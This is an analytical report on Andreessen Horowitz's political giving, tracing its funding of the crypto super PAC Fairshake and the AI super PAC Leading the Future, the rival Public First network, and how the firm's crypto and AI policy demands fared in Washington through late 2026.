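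Two other investors with crypto holdings, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Mark Cuban, stayed with Biden. Cuban doubted that the move towards Trump was about regulation at all. He called it "a bitcoin play," arguing that lower taxes, higher tariffs and global uncertainty would push up bitcoin's price. Hetzner observes that the founders did not mention venture firms' part in the troubles of 2022 and 2023, which had led regulators to look more closely at the industry.

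Scholars disagreed about how much of the founders' argument was self-interest. In *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump* (Hendrix 2024), Dave Karpf of George Washington University described an industry trying to buy favorable policy and presenting the effort as philosophy. Henry Farrell of Johns Hopkins agreed that much of it was ordinary lobbying, but thought the founders sincerely believed that entrepreneurs drive human progress. Both explanations can be true, because people who believe that their investments benefit the country have no reason to separate their own interests from the country's. A donor with that belief may give more than a purely financial calculation would justify.

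The endorsement fits poorly with the promise to be nonpartisan. Eleven days earlier, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) had repeated in *The Little Tech Agenda* that they backed politicians "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues." Taken literally, the promise allowed them to support Trump, whose crypto policy they preferred. But a president also decides on taxes, immigration and war, so supporting one because of crypto affects those policies too.

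The founders kept the two kinds of giving partly separate. They planned to support Trump with personal money, according to Chapman and Allison, while the firm funded Fairshake. Americans for Financial Reform counts about $9.8 million from the firm and its founders to Republican candidates and committees in 2024, plus $4.5 million from Andreessen to a super PAC supporting Trump. Fairshake received three times as much as those two amounts combined.

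### How Fairshake works

Fairshake raises most of its money from three companies: Coinbase, Ripple and a16z. In 2024, a16z gave $44 million, about a quarter of the total, according to Americans for Financial Reform. In the second half of 2025, the three companies gave another $74 million in almost equal parts, according to Matos in *Furious crypto lobbyists aim $193M war chest at Washington chokepoints*. With so few donors, Fairshake can raise large sums quickly and plan years ahead.

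The firm says it does not control how Fairshake spends the money. A donor who dislikes a decision can leave, as the investor Ron Conway did in August 2024 after Fairshake announced it would support the Republican in Ohio's Senate race. Losing a16z would hurt Fairshake far more than losing Conway did, so the firm's views presumably influence its decisions even if the firm gives no instructions.

Fairshake then passes money to an affiliate for each party, Protect Progress for Democratic races and Defend American Jobs for Republican ones. So the notice on an ad in a Democratic primary names a group that supports only Democrats. White's *Protect Progress*, a page of the tracker, shows that by about August in the 2026 cycle, the affiliate had $30.2 million, of which $28 million had come from other committees. It had spent nothing for or against Republicans.

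Fairshake's ads rarely mention crypto. Few people choose a senator on that issue, so the group picks whatever subject is likely to sway voters in the race. Its victories are therefore poor evidence that the public shares the industry's views, because most voters who saw the ads had no way of knowing crypto was involved.

Fairshake spends millions on a few open seats and against a few opponents, and small sums on many candidates who are likely to win anyway. Protect Progress spent $4.9 million supporting Christian Menefee in Texas and $4.2 million supporting Jasmine Clark in Georgia, together 38% of its total. It also spent between $103,000 and $113,000 on each of eight sitting House members from California and Washington State. Spending on all eight came to about $864,000, less than a single $925,000 payment for ads against Oliver Gilbert, a Democrat in Florida.

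Spending about $100,000 on a race that an incumbent is already winning shows a future member of Congress that the industry is friendly and adds a cheap victory to Fairshake's record, though it will not decide the race. The threat comes from the large sums Fairshake spends against opponents.

### Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown

Fairshake made its first big example of Katie Porter, a progressive House Democrat, by spending about $10 million against her in California's 2024 Senate race. CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) reported that one ad attacked how she had financed her campaigns and accused her of taking money from sources she claimed to refuse. Her campaign replied that billionaires and corporate interests were using misinformation to rig the primary.

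Porter came third in March and was eliminated, because only the top two candidates advance from California's all-party primary. The industry counted this as a success, but the result had other causes. Adam Schiff, a better-funded Democrat, ran ads that drew attention to the Republican Steve Garvey, who would be easier to beat in November than Porter. Schiff and Garvey each won about 32% of the vote and Porter about 15%. She would have had to double her share to advance, and one group's ads are unlikely to have halved her support.

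Sherrod Brown of Ohio was a more important target. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which crypto legislation has to pass through, and had criticized the industry, especially after FTX collapsed. In August 2024, Fairshake's network announced it would spend $12 million to support his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, according to Fortune (2024). It eventually spent about $40 million. Moreno won, and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase said the election had shown Washington that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career.

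Ohio's Republican lean was a bigger obstacle for Brown than Fairshake, though. Trump won the state by about 11 percentage points, while Brown lost by less than four. Democrats in strongly Republican states now usually lose even when they do much better than their party's presidential candidate. Fairshake's spending was also a small share of the hundreds of millions of dollars that the two sides spent on the race.

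The case for Fairshake's influence is nevertheless stronger in Ohio than in California. If 2% of voters had switched from Moreno to Brown, Brown would have won. Advertising worth $40 million might have moved that many, but the result alone can't show whether it did. The Block's *Crypto PAC Fairshake raises $116 million for 2026 midterms* (2025) is more cautious than Armstrong was, reporting only that Fairshake "helped finance" the win.

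### Money for 2026 before the 2024 votes were counted

Dixon announced the firm's gift of over $23 million on November 4, 2024, the day before the election, though Coinlive dated it to November 6. He wrote that the firm was committed whatever the result. Coinbase had promised $25 million for 2026 the week before. By then Fairshake held over $30 million in cash, and donors had promised it another $48 million for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024).

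Most political groups are nearly out of money after an election and take a year or more to recover. Fairshake had $116 million by the end of January 2025, weeks after the new Congress met. It reported $140 million that July and more than $193 million in January 2026, according to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). That was nearly $60 million more than it had spent in all of 2024. Sludge reported that the most any super PAC had spent on a midterm, excluding groups tied to party leaders, was $69 million.

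Members of Congress could see this money while they were deciding how to vote on crypto bills. Fairshake's $193 million could have paid for 19 campaigns like the one against Porter, and members who opposed the industry could not know whether one would be in their own state or district. Supporting the industry carried little risk, because few voters cared about the issue. Fairshake could therefore gain influence from money it had not spent. It could even gain influence from a defeat such as Porter's that it may not have caused, as long as other politicians believed that it had.

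But fear of Fairshake cannot explain all of the industry's support in Congress. Schwartz (2024) reported in *Venture giant a16z ramps up political push* that the Senate voted 60–38 in May 2024 to overturn the SEC's guidance on storing crypto, the measure that Biden later vetoed. By the time of the vote, Fairshake had already spent heavily against Porter, but it had not yet announced its campaign against Brown, and its fund for 2026 did not exist.

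## How did the giving spread to artificial intelligence?

In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network modeled on Fairshake. It favors light regulation of AI and one set of national rules instead of separate state laws. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders have given it $50 million.

The launch followed a defeat in Congress. Both a16z and OpenAI had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which passed the House but failed in the Senate after members of both parties opposed it, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The firm had already funded one super PAC that made opposing an industry look risky, and the defeat gave it a reason to fund another.

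### Who set it up

The other early backers were Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir; Ron Conway, an investor who had left Fairshake a year earlier; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, also helped found the network, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

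Zac Moffatt, a Republican, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, lead the super PAC Leading the Future. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that has worked for the Republican National Committee. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He had also been a Fairshake spokesperson since 2023, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). Leading the Future and Fairshake therefore share a strategist as well as their best-known donor.

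In its launch announcement, the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and politicians who support those policies. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and to publish scorecards rating candidates.

Conway had given Fairshake $500,000 before he left, and in October 2025 he surprisingly gave the AI network the same amount. Hashim and Irwin report that an aide, Jay Carney, said a year later that Conway regretted that gift too.

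### The money by date

The table combines figures from Leading the Future's first FEC filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the Washington news site NOTUS (2026), and Citation Needed's tracker page, *Leading the Future*. Think Big and American Mission are the Democratic and Republican arms of the Leading the Future network.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
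| August 22, 2025 | a16z, half attributed to each founder | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, half each | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| October 21, 2025 | Conway | $500,000 | Think Big |
| By December 31, 2025 | Lonsdale's company | $250,000 | American Mission |
| February 11, 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz, half each | $25 million | Leading the Future |

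The filing shows that the August money came from a company, A16Z Capital Management LLC, although news reports and trackers generally present it as personal gifts of $12.5 million from each founder. Below the company's entry, the filing lists half of the sum under Andreessen's name and half under Horowitz's as a "partnership attribution," without counting it again. The same bookkeeping had made the firm's gifts to Fairshake look personal. The February gift may also have come from the company, since Axios credits it to the firm as well as the founders.

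The public learned the size of the August gift only on January 30, 2026, because the committee's first report was not due until the end of January. The February gift appeared in filings released in mid-April.

The gifts in the table total $75.85 million. a16z and its founders gave 66%, the Brockmans gave 33%, and Conway, Lonsdale and Perplexity together gave about 1%. Apart from interest, contributions to the parent super PAC have stayed at $75.1 million since February 2026. Hashim and Irwin found that it received no new donations between July and September, at the height of the election campaign.

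### Why the network's own totals are higher

Leading the Future has claimed much larger sums: $100 million at its launch, $125 million by the end of 2025 and over $140 million by April 2026. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributes the $125 million to FEC filings, but the filings show far less.

Most of the $100 million announced at the launch must have been promises, because the parent super PAC had received $25.1 million when the news came out on August 26. The network later said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, and a16z went on to give $50 million, so these two commitments alone would explain the total.

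The network told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and held $70 million in cash. The $125 million probably includes both promises and money that the FEC does not track. According to Bloomberg Law, the network's federal committees reported raising $50.8 million and holding $49.6 million. About $20 million of the cash it claimed was therefore held elsewhere, most likely in its nonprofit or in state committees. If the $125 million included a second $25 million each from a16z and the Brockmans that had not yet arrived, the network had received about $75 million. That would fit the $70 million in cash, with a few million dollars already spent.

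Citation Needed gives another total, $80.8 million, by adding up what each committee raised. But $5 million of the money listed for Think Big was a transfer from its parent committee, so the total seems to include that sum twice.

### The Brockmans' missing $25 million

Leading the Future told the Times in February 2026 that the Brockmans' second gift would arrive by the end of March, but it never came. In June, Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time." He apologized that the super PAC had become a distraction for the staff. The message became public only on September 30, when the Times reported it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

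Brockman had described the donation as personal, but some OpenAI employees saw it as the leadership's attempt to block AI regulation. Ten days before the message to staff, OpenAI announced that no outside political group represented its views. Lehane's part in founding the network made that claim harder to believe. In July, some of the company's staff pledged a total of over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules. The alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind.

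a16z's share of the network's disclosed money is two-thirds because its largest partner stopped giving. If that partner's second gift had arrived, a16z's share would have been about half.

### A parent, two party arms and a nonprofit

Leading the Future collects the large gifts and passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It buys no ads for or against federal candidates itself. Transformer reports that each group received $5 million on December 15, 2025, and another $5 million on February 24, 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each then received $10 million between April and June. Leading the Future also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state elections.

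Splitting the network by party lets it send opposite messages to different voters. Koltai, who analyzed over 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found a Think Big ad in Utah that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA." In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior." Most of the money for both ads came from the same few donors, and neither ad mentioned AI.

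Leading the Future and its arms are all super PACs, so they must name their donors. But most of the arms' money came from Leading the Future, so a voter who looks up the donors to one arm, Think Big, will mainly find the parent's name. To find the names of a16z's founders, the voter has to look up Leading the Future's own report.

A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads in mid-October 2026 to support candidates who favor data centers, the large computer complexes that AI depends on. It spent $2.51 million, all on one Senate candidate, according to Transformer. Its last report before the election covered the period to September 30 and showed no donations, so voters could not see who was paying for the ads.

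Build American AI, the network's advocacy group, is a nonprofit and does not have to name its donors. It can run ads that mention candidates and judge their records on AI. According to NOTUS, if those ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat," the group only has to tell the Internal Revenue Service once a year how much it raised in total. NOTUS also reported that the super PAC Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025. The super PAC's filing shows no such payment and only $500,000 in miscellaneous spending, so the money either came from another source or was not paid that year.

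In September 2026, Moore reported that a dark money group backed by Andreessen and Brockman said it had $50 million for campaigns supporting data centers. That description fits Build American AI. If a16z or its founders supplied part of the $50 million, their political giving is larger than the Times's figure of $115.5 million, but no public record would show by how much.

Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the news site The Intercept found that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

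### Which candidates the network supports

Axios reported that Moffatt and Vlasto said they judge candidates by their "commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI," one that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities. Almost any politician could agree with that in general terms. NOTUS calls the quoted phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, and the network's choice of opponent supports that reading. Its one major target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws and was running for Congress.

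The network has not always followed its own test. It spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which Hashim and Irwin regard as far from the network's original mission. Moran's seat was safe, so the network may have been trying to win his goodwill.

Supporting both parties makes sense for a group that wants Congress to override state laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party usually has, and attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. A group with allies in only one party also loses most of its influence when control of Congress changes. And if the group wants allies from safely Democratic districts, it needs to support Democrats there.

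According to Citation Needed, though, the network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. It spent another $8.2 million against Bores and nothing against any Republican. Hashim and Irwin argue that it repeated Fairshake's mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. Their clearest example is Conway, a major Democratic donor, but the Brockmans' withdrawal cost the network 50 times as much and had more to do with anger inside OpenAI.

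### Public First, the rival network

A few months after Leading the Future appeared, former House members Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, set up a network called Public First to counter it. Public First wants safety rules for AI, more openness from AI developers and stronger government oversight. It also opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws, according to Reuters. Stewart says its goals are to protect children, defend American workers and keep the most advanced technology away from adversaries such as China.

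Fairshake and Leading the Future try to make supporting regulation look dangerous to politicians, while Public First tries to make it look safe. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The two networks are built differently. Leading the Future has a super PAC at its center, while Public First has a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit gives money to three super PACs:

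- Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, had received $15.4 million from it by early November 2026.
- Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, had received $7.9 million.
- Public First PAC, which works with both parties, had received $1 million. It raises money from individuals and passes most of it to the other two.

These figures come from Koltai, who found that Public First's ads also varied in tone depending on the audience. In Texas, Jobs and Democracy PAC supported the Democrat Colin Allred, and Defending Our Values PAC supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz. Their ads took opposite attitudes to Trump, and they did not mention AI either. In July 2026, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

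Its largest known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters reported in February that the company would spend the money to support candidates who favor regulating AI. But Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate."

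Public First Action could easily have kept to that condition. It said in June that it had raised over $80 million. Anthropic had given only $20 million of that, so other donors had supplied over $60 million, more than twice what the nonprofit passed to its super PACs. But the condition doesn't entirely separate Anthropic's money from elections, because a group with $40 million set aside for education can spend more of its other money on candidates.

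The public knows little about who gave the other $60 million. The only named donors are those who gave directly to the super PACs. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First PAC $1 million in May 2026, and that the PAC was free to spend it on candidates. Axios found that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the PAC more than $2 million. A few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe gave between $1,000 and $100,000 each to the Republican arm.

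### The two networks' receipts

The table leaves out transfers within each network. The total for Public First's super PACs is an estimate from Koltai's figures.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total the network said it had raised | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |
| Money its super PACs reported | $75.9 million | About $28 million |
| Part of that from named donors | All of it | About $4 million |
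| Largest known donor | a16z and its founders, $50 million | Anthropic, $40 million, none of it for elections |

By their own accounts, the two networks were closer in size than the filings suggest. Anthropic's second gift came after Public First's June announcement and would bring Public First's total to over $100 million. Leading the Future's $140 million probably included the $25 million that the Brockmans never paid, which would leave about $115 million.

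The gap in spending on federal candidates was also smaller than the gap in reported receipts. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million and Public First's spent $26.8 million, according to Citation Needed and PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about half of the money its super PACs had reported raising on those races and ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

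Public First campaigns for AI companies to be more open, but about 85% of its super PACs' money came from a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors. Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed more about their donors, and a16z's $50 million is public only because of their filings. Each network also has a nonprofit whose spending on issue campaigns may never appear in FEC records, so neither the $75.9 million nor the $28 million includes everything their donors paid to influence AI policy.

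## What does the firm want from Washington, and what has it got?

Andreessen Horowitz has published much of what it wants from government. It asks for federal rules that let crypto companies operate legally, and for a national AI law that punishes harmful uses, leaves model development mostly unregulated and stops states from regulating that development themselves. By early December 2026, the firm had obtained most of what a president can grant without Congress, but only one of the major laws it wanted.

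### The Little Tech agenda

The firm calls startups "Little Tech", as opposed to Big Tech. In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to startups.

The founders argue that America's economic and military strength depends on technology, and that startups produce the most important new technology. Established companies have more money and customers than startups, and they can also influence regulation. Dominant companies benefit from rules that only a large company can afford to follow, because those rules keep out new competitors. This is known as regulatory capture. The founders see signs of the resulting stagnation in US productivity growth, which is slower than it was before the 1970s, though economists have many other explanations for the slowdown.

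Andreessen and Horowitz complained that the Biden administration's regulators were stopping large companies from buying startups, that its defense and intelligence agencies favored established suppliers, and that it wanted to tax unrealized gains.

The complaint about acquisitions fits badly with the rest of the agenda because it serves venture capital better than it serves competition. When a large company buys a startup, the startup's investors are paid and a possible competitor disappears. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* mocks the firm's founders for attacking big companies while asking the government to let those companies buy small ones.

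### The case for one AI rulebook

In late 2025, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* set out nine proposals for Congress. The main idea is to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies build it. The firm wants Congress to confirm that existing criminal, civil rights and consumer laws still apply when someone uses AI, for example to commit fraud, and to give agencies the staff to enforce them. States could still police harmful uses within their borders, but Congress would take the lead on regulating model development because models cross state lines.

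The firm accepts some new duties for AI companies. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. Companies would have to tell teenagers that a chatbot is not human and have a procedure for users who mention suicide. A federal office would test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. Developers of powerful models would publish basic "AI model facts," including who built the model, when they released it and what it is for. That list does not include safety plans or outside audits.

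The firm's best argument is that the fixed costs of complying with different state laws fall hardest on startups. If keeping up with those laws took two engineers, a large company would hardly notice, but a startup with eight engineers would lose a quarter of them. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* concedes that a patchwork of state laws may burden large platforms too, but argues that it could "cripple Little Tech."

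The firm often cites the number of state bills, which exaggerates the problem. In *Who Regulates AI?*, a16z complains of more than 1,000 in a single year. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives an industry count of 1,134 bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, fewer than one in eight. Still, 131 new laws in a year are a lot for a small company to check.

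There is also a democratic argument for a national law, because Congress is the only legislature that all Americans elect. Developers can't easily train a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California can in practice set the rules for people in Ohio, who have no vote there.

The firm's other main argument is competition with China. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivaled leading American models. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, told Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that rules on model development "literally slow the process" and put American companies at a disadvantage. In its recommendations for the White House's AI action plan, the firm warned that the most important AI technologies might otherwise come from a foreign adversary.

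### What the critics answer

Many state politicians reply that they acted because Congress had not. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a South Carolina Republican's letter opposing efforts to curtail state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, defended his plans for consumer protections, saying, "We have a right to do this."

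Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, can also leave a gap if Congress doesn't replace the state rules. The moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have left such a gap for ten years. The firm's roadmap is less open to this objection because it includes federal rules, but some are weaker than the state rules they could replace. For example, a California law from September 2025 requires developers of highly advanced models to publish transparency and safety reports, which go well beyond the firm's "model facts."

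The argument about fixed costs is weaker against that California law, because few startups build models advanced enough for the law to apply to them. It works better against broad laws that reach many businesses.

Punishing harmful uses deters fraud and discrimination, for which courts can order compensation, but it would come too late after a biological attack. The firm implicitly accepts this by proposing that the federal government test for dangerous AI abilities before anyone uses them.

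Other critics point to the firm's financial interest. In a video for the left-leaning outlet More Perfect Union, Morrow and Mascorro ask what return Andreessen expects on the firm's political spending. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt, notes that Andreessen has long sat on the board of Meta, which is not a small company. The other large donor to Leading the Future is the president of OpenAI. The firm replies that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money on unsafe products that boom and then collapse.

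The firm's financial interest doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it is a reason to want independent evidence. The best-known estimate doesn't provide that, because it comes from a trade group for technology companies, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The group calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

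### What the firm invests in

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies, surveyed 18 of the firm's most notorious investments, including gambling platforms, companion chatbots, a site hosting deepfake models and financial companies implicated in fraud. Johnston (2026) argues in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm has a pattern of backing companies that exploit gaps in consumer protection, and that lax regulation would protect its profits from them.

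One example is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from the firm's startup program in October 2025. Doublespeed runs thousands of fake social media accounts on racks of real phones, so that AI-generated ads look like posts by ordinary people. Its founder, Zuhair Lakhani, has posted photos of the phones, and has said that supplement ads he had worked on earlier "should definitely be like kind of illegal." The news site 404 Media reported that the business clearly violates the rules of every major social media platform. After a hacker broke into Doublespeed's systems, the site also reported which products the fake accounts were selling.

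The survey's charge about companion apps linked to suicide fits Character.AI. The firm led its $150 million funding round in 2023. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI had declared bankruptcy after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. The families' accusations in those lawsuits don't prove that the chatbots caused the deaths.

Both examples are real, but they support a narrower conclusion than Johnston's. The survey's cases are the worst from a portfolio of many hundreds of companies, and $1 million is a tiny investment for a firm that manages over $100 billion. Johnston also warns that if the firm gets its way, "we might never update the rulebook," but the roadmap would leave deceptive advertising to existing consumer law, let Congress fill gaps in that law and require the suicide procedures described above.

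The details of the roadmap give critics a better argument. The extra protections for teenagers would apply only "when providers know users are minors," so a company could avoid the duty by not finding out its users' ages, and it would make more money that way.

### Demands and outcomes

The table shows what had become of the firm's main demands by early December 2026.

| What the firm wanted | What happened | Status |
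|---|---|---|
| An end to the SEC's crypto crackdown | The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 | Achieved, but a future SEC could reverse course |
| No tax on unrealized gains | Congress never passed Biden's proposal | Achieved for now |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025 | Achieved |
| A stablecoin law | Trump signed the GENIUS Act on July 18, 2025 | Achieved |
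| A market structure bill for crypto | The House passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025, and the Senate blocked it on September 15, 2026 | Expires on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it |
| Limits on state AI laws | The Senate removed a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill on July 1, 2025 | Failed |
| Limits on state AI laws, second attempt | Republicans left them out of the annual defense bill in December 2025 | Failed |
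| Federal action against state AI laws | Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025 | Partly achieved, since the order repeals no state law |
| A national AI law with preemption | House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 | Not passed, and the sponsors are weakening its preemption |

Most of the firm's successes required action only by the president or an agency he controls, while its failures all required action by Congress. This pattern is hard to explain simply as a result of donations, because most of the firm's money went to super PACs that try to shape Congress.

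### Why one crypto bill passed and another failed

A stablecoin is a crypto token designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to hold safe assets worth at least as much as their tokens. The Senate passed it 68–30. Fairshake's money may have helped, but the bill had other things in its favor. Issuers hold much of their reserves in US government debt, which gives the Treasury another source of loans. Trump had promised to help the industry, and his family had its own crypto business.

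The CLARITY Act, the market structure bill, would decide which agency regulates most other tokens and under what rules. In the summer of 2025, it seemed to have almost as much support. a16z crypto's *4 steps the UK can take to drive growth and protect consumers* described both bills as having "broad bipartisan support."

In the Senate, by contrast, the bill got only 49 of the 60 votes it needed in September 2026, with all the Democrats and four Republicans voting against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Some reports give the result as 50–49 in favor, but only the CBS count fits a Senate with 53 Republicans.

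Democrats objected that companies could escape securities law by selling stock-like interests as tokens. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, replied that the bill already covers anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security" (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). The vote also came seven weeks before an election, when Democrats had little reason to give Trump a victory.

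The content of the bills and the date of the vote are a better explanation for why the same senators passed one crypto bill and blocked another. Donations can't explain it, because the industry's donors stayed much the same and Fairshake's fund grew.

The firm may still get a market structure law, but Democrats, who won control of both chambers in November, would set its terms. EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026) reported on December 1 that two House Democrats had raised the possibility of a new bipartisan version of the act. Daodu adds that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill that builds on Representative Maxine Waters' bill of rights for crypto investors.

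### How preemption kept shrinking

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ten-year moratorium. Leading the Future did not exist yet, so the vote shows only how unpopular the moratorium was before the group began spending.

By that November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in," according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

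Trump then acted without Congress. His December order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Johnston says a16z "successfully pushed for" the order. The firm wanted federal action, but so did OpenAI, other large companies and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. Trump also needed little persuading, because he had himself asked Congress for the block.

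An executive order can't cancel a state law, and states kept passing AI laws. In May 2026, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed in June with a draft that would limit the states much less than the 2025 moratorium, banning only state rules on developing AI models. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all still opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers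 of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, the two sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes nearly all startups. Those developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press releases. States could not add "new substantive obligations" in those areas.

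That version won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. On November 19, Trahan announced a further change that would make the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Like the crypto bill, it expires in January.

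In 16 months, the proposals in Congress went from a ten-year block on state AI laws to a federal minimum that states may exceed. Over the same period, a16z's giving to Leading the Future rose from nothing to $50 million. Without that money, Congress might have dropped preemption altogether, but the terms still got steadily worse for the firm. The last change came 16 days after Democrats won the House, which probably explains much of it.

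### Dinners, lobbyists and government jobs

The firm can also influence government in ways that donation totals don't include. It employs lobbyists, a cost that companies report separately to Congress, and its policy staff follow bills closely from the start. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment*, Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, described "real conversations within committees" about what AI bills might contain.

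The firm's opponents lobby too. Forbes described the fight over state AI laws as a $150 million lobbying war, in which Americans for Responsible Innovation, funded partly by donors concerned with AI safety, was a leading group on the other side. Much of that sum is probably the $100 million that Leading the Future announced at its launch, which is intended for elections rather than lobbying.

The founders have described how much personal access mattered to them. In the July 2024 podcast in which they endorsed Trump, which Masnick quotes, Horowitz said they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but had failed to get a meeting with Biden. They had also asked Gensler, the SEC chair, for a meeting at least half a dozen times. Trump had given them a three-hour dinner at his New Jersey golf club, where they discussed his AI policy.

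That access grew after the election. Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping with the transition. Broadband Breakfast's *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0* counted more than a dozen policymakers and pro-technology thinkers repeating the firm's ideas.

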